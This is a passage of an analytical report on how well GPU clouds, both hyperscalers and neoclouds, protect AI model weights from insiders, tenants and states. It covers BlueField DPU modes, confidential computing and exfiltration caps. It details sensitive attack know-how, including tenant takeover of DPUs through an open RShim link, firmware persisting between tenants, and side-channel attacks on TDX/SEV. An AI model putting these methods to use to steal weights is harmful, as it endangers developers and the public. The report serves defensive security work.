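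When CoreWeave asks a customer to approve access to a physical server, it typically asks for an account that can act as administrator. Without confidential computing, anyone using that account can read decrypted weights in the host's memory. The customer can request the record of commands, but the turnaround is 24 hours, and a thief would have finished long before then. AWS says that no such login exists on a Nitro host. CoreWeave's arrangement is closer to Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google's Access Approval, so on this point it may match those two hyperscalers but not AWS.

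The guide covers servers and the clusters that run on them, which are managed with Kubernetes, the software that distributes work across servers. It does not list BMCs or DPUs, so a customer cannot tell from it whether staff need consent to use them. CoreWeave also supplies the operating system and drivers, and moves customers to a new version when an old one reaches the end of its life. An insider who could alter one of those releases could affect a customer's server without needing permission to log in.

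Crusoe, another neocloud, has a stricter default. Rishabh Sinha of its support team writes in *How-To* that support access is off on every managed Kubernetes cluster until the customer enables it, and that enabling it in advance makes repairs much faster. But Crusoe's *Support access* mentions a default firewall rule that lets any internet address reach the port through which administrators control the cluster. A login should still protect that port, though an AI developer guarding valuable weights would want to narrow the rule. The support setting applies to the cluster and does not establish who can reach the hardware below it.

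In late 2025, CoreWeave was still developing an attestation system to verify GPUs, DPUs and processors, from firmware to running software. According to the October 2026 announcement, CoreWeave's attestation services "allow" customers to verify the infrastructure, and a key manager can require valid evidence before releasing a secret. However, CoreWeave's list of release notes had no entry for attestation as of 24 October. The service may be available only to selected customers, or the announcement may have come before the documentation.

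Much depends on who checks the signed evidence. If customers receive it and compare it with the supplier's published values, they can detect altered firmware even when CoreWeave has missed it. If CoreWeave's own service makes the comparison and reports a match, customers have to trust CoreWeave. It is unclear from the announcement who makes the comparison.

Of the six layers, in-use protection matters most for weights in service, and it is the least finished. CoreWeave intends to extend NVIDIA's confidential computing across processors, GPUs and the NVLink connections between GPUs, including on the eight-GPU HGX Rubin NVL8 servers it expected to receive in the last quarter of 2026. It plans to begin with some bare-metal environments and add Kubernetes later, but it gives no date for the protection. Until the protection is available, the framework's main barrier between CoreWeave's staff and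 decrypted weights is the consent process.

CoreWeave promises not to train or improve its own models with customers' prompts, data, weights or outputs, and points out that it does not compete with them as a model provider. AI developers may well care about this, since the hyperscalers sell their own models. But the promise adds no technical barrier to theft, and the framework is supposed to replace exactly this kind of assurance.

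**Network encryption.** CoreWeave encrypts its backbone with MACsec, a standard that protects Ethernet traffic between the two devices on a link. This should stop someone who taps a cable between sites from reading the traffic. But MACsec covers only one link at a time, as AWS explains in the guide to its own MACsec service, so the equipment at each junction handles the traffic without that protection. An intruder who controls that equipment could still read any weights the customer had not encrypted separately. CoreWeave's *Direct Connect*, which provides private connections from a customer's premises, offers MACsec on dedicated lines but not on virtual ones.

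None of the six layers protects a customer from other tenants. CoreWeave uses an older part of its design for that, described in its security architecture guide. Each customer gets whole servers with no hypervisor, and a BlueField-3 DPU in each server boots it over the network, filters its traffic and keeps each tenant on a separate virtual network. A more recent introduction to the platform's security says only that "supported" servers have DPUs, so a customer would need to ask about the exact machines it will rent. CoreWeave's customers lose little flexibility by renting whole servers, because basically all of them use whole machines anyway, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*.

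There is less public evidence for CoreWeave's framework than for AWS's Nitro. CoreWeave refers readers to its Trust Center, which lists SOC 2 and three ISO certifications. These show that auditors examined its security controls. CoreWeave provides detailed reports on request, so prospective customers may learn more than the public can. But in mid-November the Trust Center had no technical account of the six layers and nothing comparable to NCC Group's published review. By the standard of parity set out earlier, CoreWeave would fall short on evidence even if its protections were as strong as AWS's.

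### Hyperscaler hardware in another company's building

A company that doubts all this can have the hyperscaler's own machines installed in its data centre. In December 2025, AWS announced AI Factories, which place NVIDIA GPUs, Trainium chips, and AWS networking and software in a customer's existing data centre. According to SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings sovereign AI on-prem with new AI Factories* (2025), AWS mainly intends them for governments and regulated industries. The customer supplies the building, power and network connection, and AWS handles deployment, operations and maintenance.

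AWS therefore operates the security layer, and a customer who buys this protection still has to trust AWS's engineers and firmware updates. A neocloud that hosted such machines would be renting space to AWS and would not gain a security system it could run itself.

Physical access could become harder to control, because the customer or its landlord owns the building. A buyer of an AI Factory should find out whether AWS limits its security commitments there as it does for Outposts.

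CoreWeave released a similar product, Omni, in March 2026. It runs CoreWeave's platform in the customer's data centre, so an AI developer could keep its weights in a building it guards itself, but CoreWeave's staff would still operate the platform.

### What the case for buying assumes

Buying gives the same protection only if all of these claims hold:

1. A purchased DPU keeps tenants apart as reliably as an in-house card, even when a tenant has full administrator rights on its server.
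2. GPU confidential computing stops the operator's staff from reading weights in use, at a speed that AI developers will accept.
3. Competent outsiders have examined the firmware that attestation identifies, so that a valid signature vouches for code worth trusting.
4. Suppliers protect their signing keys and certificate authorities at least as well as a hyperscaler protects its own.
5. Neoclouds configure the parts correctly, patch them quickly and leave no side entrance through a BMC or management network.
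6. AI developers insist on these protections and check the evidence themselves.
7. Suppliers put enough of their larger market into security to keep up with what hyperscalers spend on their own designs.

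## The case that neither is enough against a state attacker

Even if all seven of those claims are true and every hyperscaler describes its own hardware accurately, one of the most capable states might still take the weights from either kind of cloud. It could recruit staff, tamper with parts before delivery, or pick up the faint signals that chips give off as they work. Against such an attacker, controlling who can enter the building and how much data can leave it may matter more than who designed the network card.

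A 2025 essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, claims that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a high-priority operation by a highly capable state. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on 21 experts and likewise concludes that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Both conclusions are expert judgements, and neither is based on a trial attack. IAPS adds that AI chips probably have poor defences against side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets such as encryption keys from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Outside researchers find this hard to check because AWS's and NVIDIA's chip designs are both proprietary.

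### An isolated network with an enclave inside it

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes in detail what a lab would need at the top of RAND's scale. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026, and the web edition, updated on 4 June under the same version number, lists 43 controls. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. It is meant to let labs reach this level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on their present path will probably automate AI research before they have such protection.

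The assumed attacker is the strongest that RAND describes, an operation of about 1,000 people with several years, up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of anything public. The main intended user is a lab close to automating its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a lab to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The lab could therefore tolerate a network that no customer can reach.

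That network has no connection to the outside world. It can span several sites, but the machines that handle weights sit in Weight Enclaves, separate compartments that each occupy a single facility. Training, fine-tuning and inference all happen there. An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and signed, and researchers cannot write and run code in it interactively. Experiments that AI models devise run in confined machines elsewhere on the network.

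Many of the other requirements concern buildings and people, so neither a Nitro Card nor a BlueField DPU can meet them. Enclave servers must sit in shielded racks that reduce the power of radio emissions by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels). At least two people with the lab's highest clearance must be present whenever anyone is inside. The lab vets them as thoroughly as a private company can, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough without government help.

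### A cap on what can leave

The draft also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if an intruder controls every server inside. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB through its connections, however they broke in. Weights suit this defence because they are so large. IAPS points out that a person can memorise an idea or pass it on in conversation, but cannot do either with terabytes of numbers.

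If a model takes up $S$ bits and the cap permits $r$ bits per second, copying it out takes at least

$$t = \frac{S}{r}.$$

A model with 500 billion weights stored at 16 bits each occupies 1 terabyte, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, a full copy takes $8 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, about 93 days.

A thief may not need a full copy of the weights. If four bits per weight and a quarter of the weights are enough, as RAND thought possible for some models, the file is 16 times smaller. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a permitted rate because it depends on the model and the attacker, so the caps below are only examples.

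| Outgoing rate | Full copy (1 TB) | Reduced copy (62.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s, one uncapped port | 20 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| 10 Mb/s | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 6 days |
| 100 kb/s | 2.5 years | 58 days |
| 10 kb/s | 25 years | 19 months |

The 1 Mb/s cap looks comfortable in the middle column but less so in the right column. State-sponsored Chinese groups have stayed hidden in American networks for months or years, according to IAPS, so even a 100 kb/s cap might be too high. A thief would probably need longer than these figures suggest, because stolen data has to share the link with legitimate traffic. But if several enclaves hold copies of the model, an intruder in three of them could take a different third from each and finish in a third of the time.

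The cap also limits how much text the lab can serve. At about six bytes a word, 1 Mb/s carries roughly 20,000 words a second, which is plenty for a research group but far too little for a popular chatbot. Text compresses much better than weights do, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the model's output and then lowering the cap. It also describes a stricter arrangement in which a weaker model writes the full text and the most capable model only answers short questions from it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

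*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) counts strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences. But a limit works only if it covers every route out. IAPS lists management networks and covert channels as possible routes for stolen weights, so a cap on the main link would achieve little if the BMCs had a separate connection to the outside. It also wouldn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, which is a concern because the draft has labs use encrypted drives for transfers too large for the cap. The cap gives little protection to research ideas either, since they can fit in a short document.

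Either kind of cloud could install such a cap, at least in a hall it reserves for one developer. A DPU or Nitro Card might also limit each server's traffic, but the operator or supplier can change the firmware that enforces that limit. A simple device at the boundary would require trusting much less hardware and software.

### Tampering with the AI chip

Weights are unencrypted inside an AI chip while it computes with them, so a thief with physical access might try to read them. The draft therefore requires tamper protection for the chip's computing cores and memory as well as its root of trust. The chip might erase its sensitive data when it detects an attack. The protection has to begin during design and manufacture, because someone who can alter a chip at the factory can add a back door that bypasses all the later defences. The lab tests a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, for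 instance to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware.

Today's commercial chips don't provide enough protection against a state attacker. Thiergart and colleagues note that suppliers exclude physical attacks from their security promises, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell still depends on the host processor for some of its protection. A better network card cannot fix either problem, so a hyperscaler and a neocloud that rent out the same NVIDIA GPU have the same weaknesses.

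In-house design could help more with the AI chip itself. Security features have to be in the design before manufacturing starts, and Thiergart and colleagues urge labs to approach suppliers years ahead. AWS could add tamper protection to Trainium without having to persuade NVIDIA. But that advantage would come from designing the AI chip, which AWS does for only some of its servers.

### Does the draft favour in-house design?

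Control SA-20 in the US government's general catalogue of security controls seems to support the hyperscalers. It tells organisations to "reimplement or custom develop" critical components. The reasoning is similar to AWS's. If an organisation can't trust a component and no other control reduces the risk enough, a customised replacement makes standard attacks less likely to work. If the organisation can't find another supplier and decides against building the component itself, the catalogue suggests closer auditing and tighter restrictions on access to source code.

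However, this support is weaker than it looks. Thiergart and colleagues apply SA-20 only where supply-chain risk is unacceptable, and they do not name the components that meet this condition. They also want the organisation to keep the source code, build scripts and tests so that it can maintain the component. In this draft, that organisation is mainly the AI lab, and a lab that rents servers from AWS does not hold the source code of Nitro's firmware. To the lab, a Nitro Card is a supplier's product, much like a BlueField. SA-20 applies better to parts that the lab itself develops or commissions.

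Other controls call for several suppliers. SR-3(1) is meant to remove single points of failure by diversifying suppliers where the market allows, and the guidance on SA-17 favours components that more than one company can provide. SC-29 requires every link between sites to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers.

A second supplier makes theft harder only if the thief has to defeat both suppliers' products. Two encryption devices in a row, one from each supplier, have this effect because the second still protects the data if the first has a flaw. But if a cloud buys half its servers' network cards from each supplier, and both groups of servers hold the same weights, the thief only has to defeat the weaker card. Splitting the purchase this way mainly keeps the service running when one supplier fails.

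This gives hyperscalers a modest advantage. On an AWS server with NVIDIA GPUs, AWS's card controls the network and NVIDIA's chip does the computing, so two companies' designs stand between an outsider and the weights. A neocloud that buys its DPUs, GPUs and switches from NVIDIA depends on one company at several layers, so stolen NVIDIA signing keys could do more damage there. It could reduce this dependence by buying some of the parts elsewhere, though the system might then be less tightly integrated.

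### RAND's data centre for running models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities built specifically to run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which are links that can physically carry data in only one direction. A data diode might have a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. The parts communicate under mathematically verified rules. AWS's Isolation Engine relies on similar proofs, but for one component of a general-purpose cloud. RAND wants engineers to include only the functions the facility needs, which should also leave them less to prove.

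A data centre with diodes still needs a cap on how much data leaves. If it answers questions, it must send the answers out, and a diode does not limit the volume of data flowing in the permitted direction. Without a cap, an intruder who reached the outgoing side could send out weights along with the answers.

Comer and Young (2026) reached a design of this kind in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from March 2026 on protecting an AI data centre from a state. Comer works at RAND, and the slides probably describe an earlier stage of the same project. The two started with the losses they wanted to prevent, then cut every unnecessary step and feature. The result was custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few people on site and a service that may be slow or intermittent. They concluded that the usual alternative, "general purpose + controls", has "limited upside".

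Nitro and the equivalents that GPU clouds can buy both belong to that alternative, since they add controls to machines that run whatever software a customer chooses. AWS can replace Nitro's firmware while customers keep working, which in a facility with fixed software would give an attacker another way in. But the slides report no attack on either kind of system, so the verdict is an untested design judgement.

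RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the facilities unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves the public and changes its models every few months could hardly run its main business from one. RAND also says that proven technologies are enough to build such a facility today, whereas the IFP essay described adequate protection as years away. The two views may be compatible, because RAND is describing a narrower service and still recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step.

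A customer cannot yet ask a cloud for an official certificate at this level either. The US standards agency NIST published its first draft on the subject in July 2026. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and give basic recommendations. They leave the site, the building, the supply chain and personnel, where a state has some of its best options, to a separate initiative. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* looks at existing general standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. It considers only data centres that one company owns and uses for training. It warns that other ownership models and inference bring further complications, and both apply to a rented GPU cloud that serves models.

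### Most hosting aims lower

Few developers are trying to stop a billion-dollar operation today. According to the IFP essay, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no specific measures for its most dangerous models. Both may have changed their plans since 2025. Even if they have, a model sold to the public needs some path to the internet, which rules out the isolation that the SL5 draft requires.

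The choice of server hardware can matter a great deal against criminals and dishonest employees, because a stolen password is of little use on a server with no administrator login. The IFP essay also predicts that AI will strengthen attackers with few resources. If that is right, a small gang may soon be able to carry out attacks that RAND's scale assigns to a much larger team.

Server hardware can also make theft harder for a state. Even a rich intelligence agency has a limited number of specialists and undisclosed software flaws, and cannot give every target top priority. If ordinary methods fail, it may have to use resources it would rather save for other targets. Irregular describes confidential computing as a promising part of a system for protecting dangerous models' weights, and the SL5 draft requires similar functions in the AI chip itself. Server protection therefore still matters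 at the highest security level, but only alongside the cap, the building and the vetted staff.

A developer may also host the same model with several clouds. An attacker can then choose where to steal it, so excellent protection at a hyperscaler will not help if a neocloud protects a copy with a weaker card.

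## Does a purchased network processor isolate tenants as well as an in-house card?

AWS isolates bare-metal tenants with its Nitro Cards, and neoclouds that follow NVIDIA's reference designs do so with BlueField DPUs. The two cards can do much the same job, but NVIDIA sells BlueField to many kinds of buyer, and a neocloud has to change a factory setting before the card reliably keeps a tenant out.

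### A computer on the network card

A BlueField combines one of NVIDIA's ConnectX network adapters with a complete small computer. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an article for the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, lists its parts as Arm processor cores, memory, a copy of Linux, a management port and its own BMC. BlueField-3, on general sale since early 2023, handles 400 gigabits per second. NVIDIA says BlueField-4, the successor for the Vera Rubin generation, doubles that speed and has a 64-core processor.

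The operator runs its network software on this small computer. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN and Argus* describes a setup for bare-metal servers in which the software gives each tenant private virtual networks, assigns the addresses on them, and controls whether those networks can exchange traffic with each other or with the outside world. In the setup from NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2025), the card acts as the server's router, so the operator decides where the server's traffic can go.

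NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* explains how the card can apply such rules without slowing traffic down. At start-up, the card's hardware switch blocks the server's network access until software on the Arm cores has loaded an initial set of rules. After that, the first packet of each new connection goes to the Arm cores, where software checks it and adds an entry for that connection to the switch. The switch uses this entry to handle later packets without sending them to the Arm cores.

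These rules confine a tenant only if the tenant cannot change the card.

### Who controls the card

BlueField has three operating modes, which differ in how far the card trusts the server it is plugged into.

| Mode | What the card's own processor does | What the server's administrator can do to the card | Factory default for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | Nothing useful; the card works as an ordinary network adapter | Configure it and change its mode | SuperNICs, the cards for traffic between GPU servers |
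| DPU mode | Runs the operator's network rules | Update its firmware, change its mode, install a new operating system on it | DPUs |
| DPU mode with zero trust | Runs the operator's network rules | Use the network; the operator can block the rest | No card |

In plain DPU mode, NVIDIA assumes that the server's administrator is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a company that owns both the server and the card, since the same staff probably run both and will find it convenient to manage the card from the server.

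Zero-trust mode is for operators who cannot make this assumption. It can stop the server from taking ownership of the card's network port, reading the card's hardware counters, using its tracing tool or overwriting its firmware. It can also close RShim, a private link from the server to the card's processor. The operator then manages the card through its operating system or BMC, and the server's administrator cannot switch the mode off.

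The operator still has to apply the mode properly. NVIDIA lets operators set the restrictions individually, so one cloud's "zero trust" may be looser than another's. The sample command in the documentation turns off four of the five functions by name but leaves out firmware updates. The general restriction may already cover firmware updates, but a careful operator would check. According to NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, most of the restrictions take effect immediately, but closing RShim requires a power cycle, so the link stays open if a technician hands over the server without one.

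### Why the default fails on bare metal

A bare-metal tenant usually is the server's administrator. In DPU mode the card therefore trusts the very person it is supposed to confine.

With RShim open, the server can use NVIDIA's normal set-up procedure to reset the card's processor and install a new operating system on it. By default, the administrator can also put the card into NIC mode. On a BlueField-3, that leaves the Arm cores inactive, so the operator's rules stop running and only the data centre's switches are left to contain the tenant. The operator can lock this option, but has to know to do so.

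In June 2026 NVIDIA wrote that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the policies BlueField enforces, because the card isolates its security functions from the server. That cannot be true of a card in default mode on a bare-metal server. The claim fairly describes what zero-trust mode is meant to achieve, provided the card's software has no exploitable flaws.

One such flaw is CVE-2025-23299, a memory error in a management interface of BlueField and ConnectX cards. Nanos and colleagues report that it may let someone who already has high privileges on the machine run their own code. They argue that an open RShim link gives a tenant a direct path to the flaw, although the public advisory does not name RShim as the affected component. Clouds therefore need to keep the card's firmware up to date as well as choose the right mode.

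A tenant who takes over the card on its own server removes the rules that confined that server, but does not immediately get anyone else's model weights. What it can reach next depends on how much the switches, the storage system and the cards in other servers trust traffic from the tenant's server.

The next customer to rent the server may be at greater risk. Clouds commonly wipe the drives and reinstall the operating system between tenants, but this leaves the card's firmware and Linux system unchanged because they are stored on the card. The cloud would have to restore several pieces, because NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v2.9.0* lists separate firmware for BlueField-3's network adapter, its BMC and its root-of-trust chip. A root of trust should detect firmware without a valid signature, but not necessarily a changed setting or an extra program in the card's Linux system.

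An altered card could be especially dangerous to model weights because the card can evidently read at least some of the server's memory. NVIDIA sells a monitoring service for BlueField called Argus, which NVIDIA says looks for intruders by examining pieces of that memory from the card, without help from the server's own software. On a server without confidential computing, the server's memory holds decrypted weights. Malicious software on the card might be able to read them, unless the new tenant's system limits which memory the card can reach.

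Nanos and colleagues recommend reinstalling the card's operating system and firmware between tenants, as well as closing RShim. Both steps matter, because switching to zero-trust mode keeps the next tenant out but doesn't remove anything an earlier tenant left behind.

### How often clouds get it wrong

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often GPU clouds leave the RShim link open. SemiAnalysis tested GPU clouds between April and July 2026 and examined 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth, but it looked for an open RShim link at only a handful of them. Nanos and colleagues report "at least one misconfigured host where the RShim path was present". They do not name the provider or say how many servers they checked, so the finding is not enough to estimate a rate. They also do not report using the link to alter a card or reach another tenant. They say that every provider in the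 wider study either confirmed a fix in writing or had a fix that SemiAnalysis verified.

One case is enough to show that a commercial cloud can rent out a server with this fault. It also illustrates the hyperscalers' argument that a bought card comes with functions its supplier included for other customers. A company that manages its own servers may want RShim, but a cloud that rents out bare metal needs it closed.

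The fault is easy to avoid, though. NVIDIA's deployment guides for bare-metal clouds specify zero-trust mode and include a step to confirm that it is on, so an operator who follows them should end up with the link closed. It is harder to close the link on thousands of servers and keep it closed. When a network card fails, for instance, a replacement straight from the factory will be in the default mode.

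### The network between the GPUs

A GPU server normally connects to two networks. The front-end (north-south) network links it to users, storage and the internet. The back-end (east-west) network links it to other GPU servers at much higher speed and can carry pieces of a large model.

Until recently, the DPU protected only the first of these. The back-end network has its own cards, which are configured by software on the server, and on bare metal the tenant controls that software. BlueField-3 cards sold as SuperNICs for this network ship in NIC mode, which treats the server as trusted. Isolation there depends largely on the switches and how the operator configures them, and Nanos and colleagues found mistakes in that configuration too. A cloud could therefore configure every DPU correctly and still leave a path between tenants.

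BlueField Astra, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026 for Vera Rubin NVL72, is meant to close this gap. It adds a dedicated connection inside the server from the BlueField-4 DPU to each ConnectX-9 SuperNIC. According to NVIDIA, the operator sends policies to the DPU through a separate management port, and the DPU programs the SuperNICs, which enforce the policies in hardware. The tenant can move data through the SuperNICs at full speed but cannot see or change their settings. NVIDIA says this gives the DPU control of all network traffic to and from the server for the first time.

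Astra also makes the DPU a more valuable target, because whoever controls it controls both networks. An open management link would therefore be worse on an Astra server than on an older one.

Astra also does not control traffic on NVLink, which joins the 72 GPUs in a rack, because that traffic does not pass through the SuperNICs. This matters little to a developer that rents whole racks, but a cloud that splits a rack between customers has to isolate them on NVLink by other means. NVIDIA offers Astra only in "select" Rubin systems with ConnectX-9 cards, so the smaller eight-GPU Rubin servers may not have it. NVIDIA's July 2026 description covers only bare-metal clouds that use Spectrum-X, its Ethernet system, whereas many GPU clusters use InfiniBand.

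Customers are already using BlueField-4, which is in every GPU tray of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. According to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA次世代GPU「Rubin」動作開始。AIエージェントでBlackwell GB200比最大4.8倍のスループット* (2026), CoreWeave opened the system to customers on 30 September. By then, CoreWeave had installed hundreds of Rubin GPUs across several regions, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was using the system in production. NVIDIA told investors on 17 November that the system had shipped.

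It is less clear whether customers have this protection. Astra works only if the operator runs its network controls on the DPU, and none of the six layers in the security framework that CoreWeave announced in October mentions Astra or BlueField. CoreWeave may well use Astra anyway, since the framework focuses on keeping CoreWeave away from customers' data, but an AI developer would have to ask CoreWeave to find out.

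### BlueField beside Nitro

The fairest comparison is between Nitro and a BlueField in zero-trust mode, because no competent operator would knowingly give a bare-metal tenant a card in default mode. The entries for Nitro are based mainly on AWS's own descriptions. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* lists the firmware packages for the older BlueField-2's BMC and root-of-trust chip as signed, and NVIDIA presumably holds the signing keys.

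| Question | BlueField in zero-trust mode | Nitro Card |
|---|---|---|
| Who can log in? | The operator's administrators, through the card's operating system or BMC; not the tenant | Nobody, according to AWS; staff can use only a limited set of commands |
| Who signs the firmware? | Presumably NVIDIA; the operator chooses the network software | AWS |
| What survives a change of tenant? | Everything on the card, until the operator reinstalls it; the tenant should have been unable to alter it | The firmware, which AWS says no tenant can overwrite and the server checks at every start |
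| Does it cover the GPU-to-GPU network? | Not with a BlueField-3 DPU alone; with Astra, yes, apart from NVLink | AWS's statement that the cards handle all outside connections implies that it does, apart from NVLink |
| What have outsiders examined? | Nanos and colleagues checked for an open link at a handful of clouds; they did not review the card's code | NCC Group reviewed the design of the administrative interfaces in 2023, but not the cards or their firmware |

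The two designs seem to isolate tenants about equally well when a hostile tenant has only the server it rents. Both put the isolation rules on a separate computer that the server cannot control. On GPU servers older than Vera Rubin, a neocloud also needs well-configured switches to get the same isolation on the back-end network.

The gap widens if the tenant can also steal an operator's password. Someone who logs in to a BlueField's operating system as administrator can turn off zero-trust mode, as can someone who logs in to the card's BMC. A neocloud therefore has to guard those logins and keep every tenant off the network they use. If AWS's account is accurate, a Nitro server has no equivalent login, and AWS does not have to remember to change a factory setting on each card.

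There is little evidence about how well either one isolates tenants. NCC Group's review is more thorough than SemiAnalysis's check for an open link, but neither examined the code that keeps tenants apart. For now, a neocloud can plausibly claim to match Nitro's isolation on servers it has configured well, but a customer should not assume that it has configured them well.

### A test that would decide it

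A trial on rented servers could settle most of the question, with the same rules for AWS and for a neocloud:

1. Testers rent bare-metal GPU servers, chosen at random, with the same administrator rights as any customer. They try to reach, reconfigure and overwrite the network cards.
2. They try to contact servers that they have rented under a second account, over both the front-end and the back-end network.
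3. On some of the servers, the operator plants a harmless change on the card before the testers return the machine. The usual clean-up then runs, and an independent party checks whether the change is gone and whether the signed fingerprints of the card's software match the published values.

The sample has to be much larger than a handful. If a fraction $p$ of a cloud's servers have an open link, the chance that $n$ servers picked at random all look clean is

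$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 1\%$, this chance falls below 5% only when $n$ reaches about 300. A clean result on five servers would be weak evidence, since a cloud with one faulty server in ten would pass that test 59% of the time.

An AI developer that rents thousands of servers can do part of the first step on all of them. A server's administrator can check from the server whether the RShim link is present, and NVIDIA's configuration tool marks the card's mode as read-only when zero trust is on. But a tampered card could return false results, so the developer still needs the signed fingerprints in the third step. BlueField-3 can already supply these, but AWS would have to start giving customers the fingerprints for its Nitro Cards.

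## Does GPU confidential computing remove the need to trust the cloud operator?

A well-configured DPU keeps other customers out of a server, but the cloud's own staff still control the machine around it. GPU confidential computing is meant to keep the staff out too. It comes close against attackers who work through software, but it offers much less protection against someone who can open the server, and the chip makers don't claim otherwise.

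### From encrypted file to first answer

Suppose a lab wants to serve a 400 GB model from a neocloud's server with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs. The lab encrypts the weights on its own premises and keeps the key in a key service it runs itself.

The operator stores the encrypted file. Its staff can see the file's size, when it moves and which servers fetch it, and they can delay or delete it. They can also keep a copy. The copy is useless without the key, but the lab then has to keep that key secret for as long as the model matters.

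Next, the operator starts a confidential virtual machine from an image that the lab built. With Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory under a key that the hypervisor never holds, and records a fingerprint of the software it loaded. The operator decides when and where the virtual machine starts. It could start a doctored image, but the fingerprint would be different. This step needs a hypervisor, which bare-metal clouds normally leave out, so the cloud or the lab has to add one.

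The GPUs then join the protected environment. NVIDIA publishes little about how this works inside the chip, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, inferred it by intercepting what NVIDIA's software sent to an H100, an older GPU. The driver inside the virtual machine and a small processor on the GPU agree on a secret, then derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU also restricts what the host can read. When the researchers scanned the control registers that an operator can normally read, about 8% returned values with confidential computing off and only 0.02% with it on. That still leaves 1,042 readable fields, and NVIDIA has not documented what they all do. The operator can also reset or unplug a GPU at any time.

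Software in the virtual machine has to verify that each GPU is genuine. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the chip at the factory, and the GPU signs a report of its firmware and settings with a second key derived from that identity. The software traces the signature back to NVIDIA through a chain of certificates, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of them have been revoked, and compares the report with the values NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver. The operator can cut the connection to NVIDIA's service, so a careful lab treats a missing response as a failed check.

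The virtual machine now sends evidence from the processor and the GPUs to the lab's key service. The service checks that a genuine Intel processor started exactly the image the lab built, that the firmware is recent enough and that the GPUs passed. It releases the key only after these checks succeed, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The operator can see that this exchange is happening and can block it, but blocking it reveals nothing about the weights.

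The virtual machine uses the key to decrypt the weights in its own memory. The GPUs cannot read that memory, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights again and puts them in an ordinary shared buffer, where the operator can see only encrypted data. The GPUs copy the weights from the buffer and decrypt them internally. At the rates in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, these extra steps would increase the time each GPU needs to load its 50 GB share from one second to about 14, but the delay occurs only when the service starts.

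Users' prompts then arrive and answers leave over encrypted connections. The operator can still measure the traffic and stop the server, since confidential computing does not guarantee availability. It also does not protect the lab from an intruder in the lab's own software, which holds the key and, briefly, the readable weights.

### What leaks to the host

GPU confidential computing is designed to protect against an attacker who, as Gu and colleagues describe, controls the host's operating system, hypervisor and boot firmware and can reach the GPU through the BMC. If the protection holds, an attacker can no longer use a stolen BMC password to get the weights, which makes two of the five paths in this comparison much less dangerous.

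Gu and colleagues found leaks on the H100. The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU but leaves the labels around them readable, so a hostile host can follow the commands' progress. The host may also be able to repeat, drop or reorder some commands. The time a large memory transfer takes reveals something about its size. None of this exposes the weights themselves, and the researchers reported all of it to NVIDIA.

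A larger uncertainty concerns CUDA, the NVIDIA software that transfers the weights to the GPU. The researchers saw it fetch suitable keys and call encryption functions, but much of CUDA is closed source and they could not trace the data all the way, so they rated both the secrecy and the integrity of the transfer as unknown. The encryption probably works as NVIDIA describes, since failing to encrypt bulk data would be a glaring mistake, but relying on it still means trusting NVIDIA.

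The processor's side has had more scrutiny, and its record is worse. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth*, an April 2026 essay on the blog Unmitigated Risk, lists attacks on TDX or SEV in 2018 and in every year from 2023 to 2026. StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, let a hostile host interfere with programs inside confidential virtual machines on five generations of AMD processors. TDXRay reconstructed users' prompts to a language model word for word from how the model's software used the processor's cache. HyperTheft, from 2024, extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted memory. HyperTheft may be harder to repeat against a model served from GPUs, because the model's weights pass through the processor's memory only when the service loads them.

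Such attacks require control of the host but not physical access, so an operator is well placed to mount them. Intel and AMD can usually fix them with new firmware, but the operator has to install it. A lab can protect itself by refusing to release its key to a processor with old firmware, but it also relies on the chip maker to mark old versions as unsafe promptly. Unmitigated Risk cites 2022 research in which vulnerable Intel machines kept their trusted status for months after disclosure.

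### Which machines support the mode

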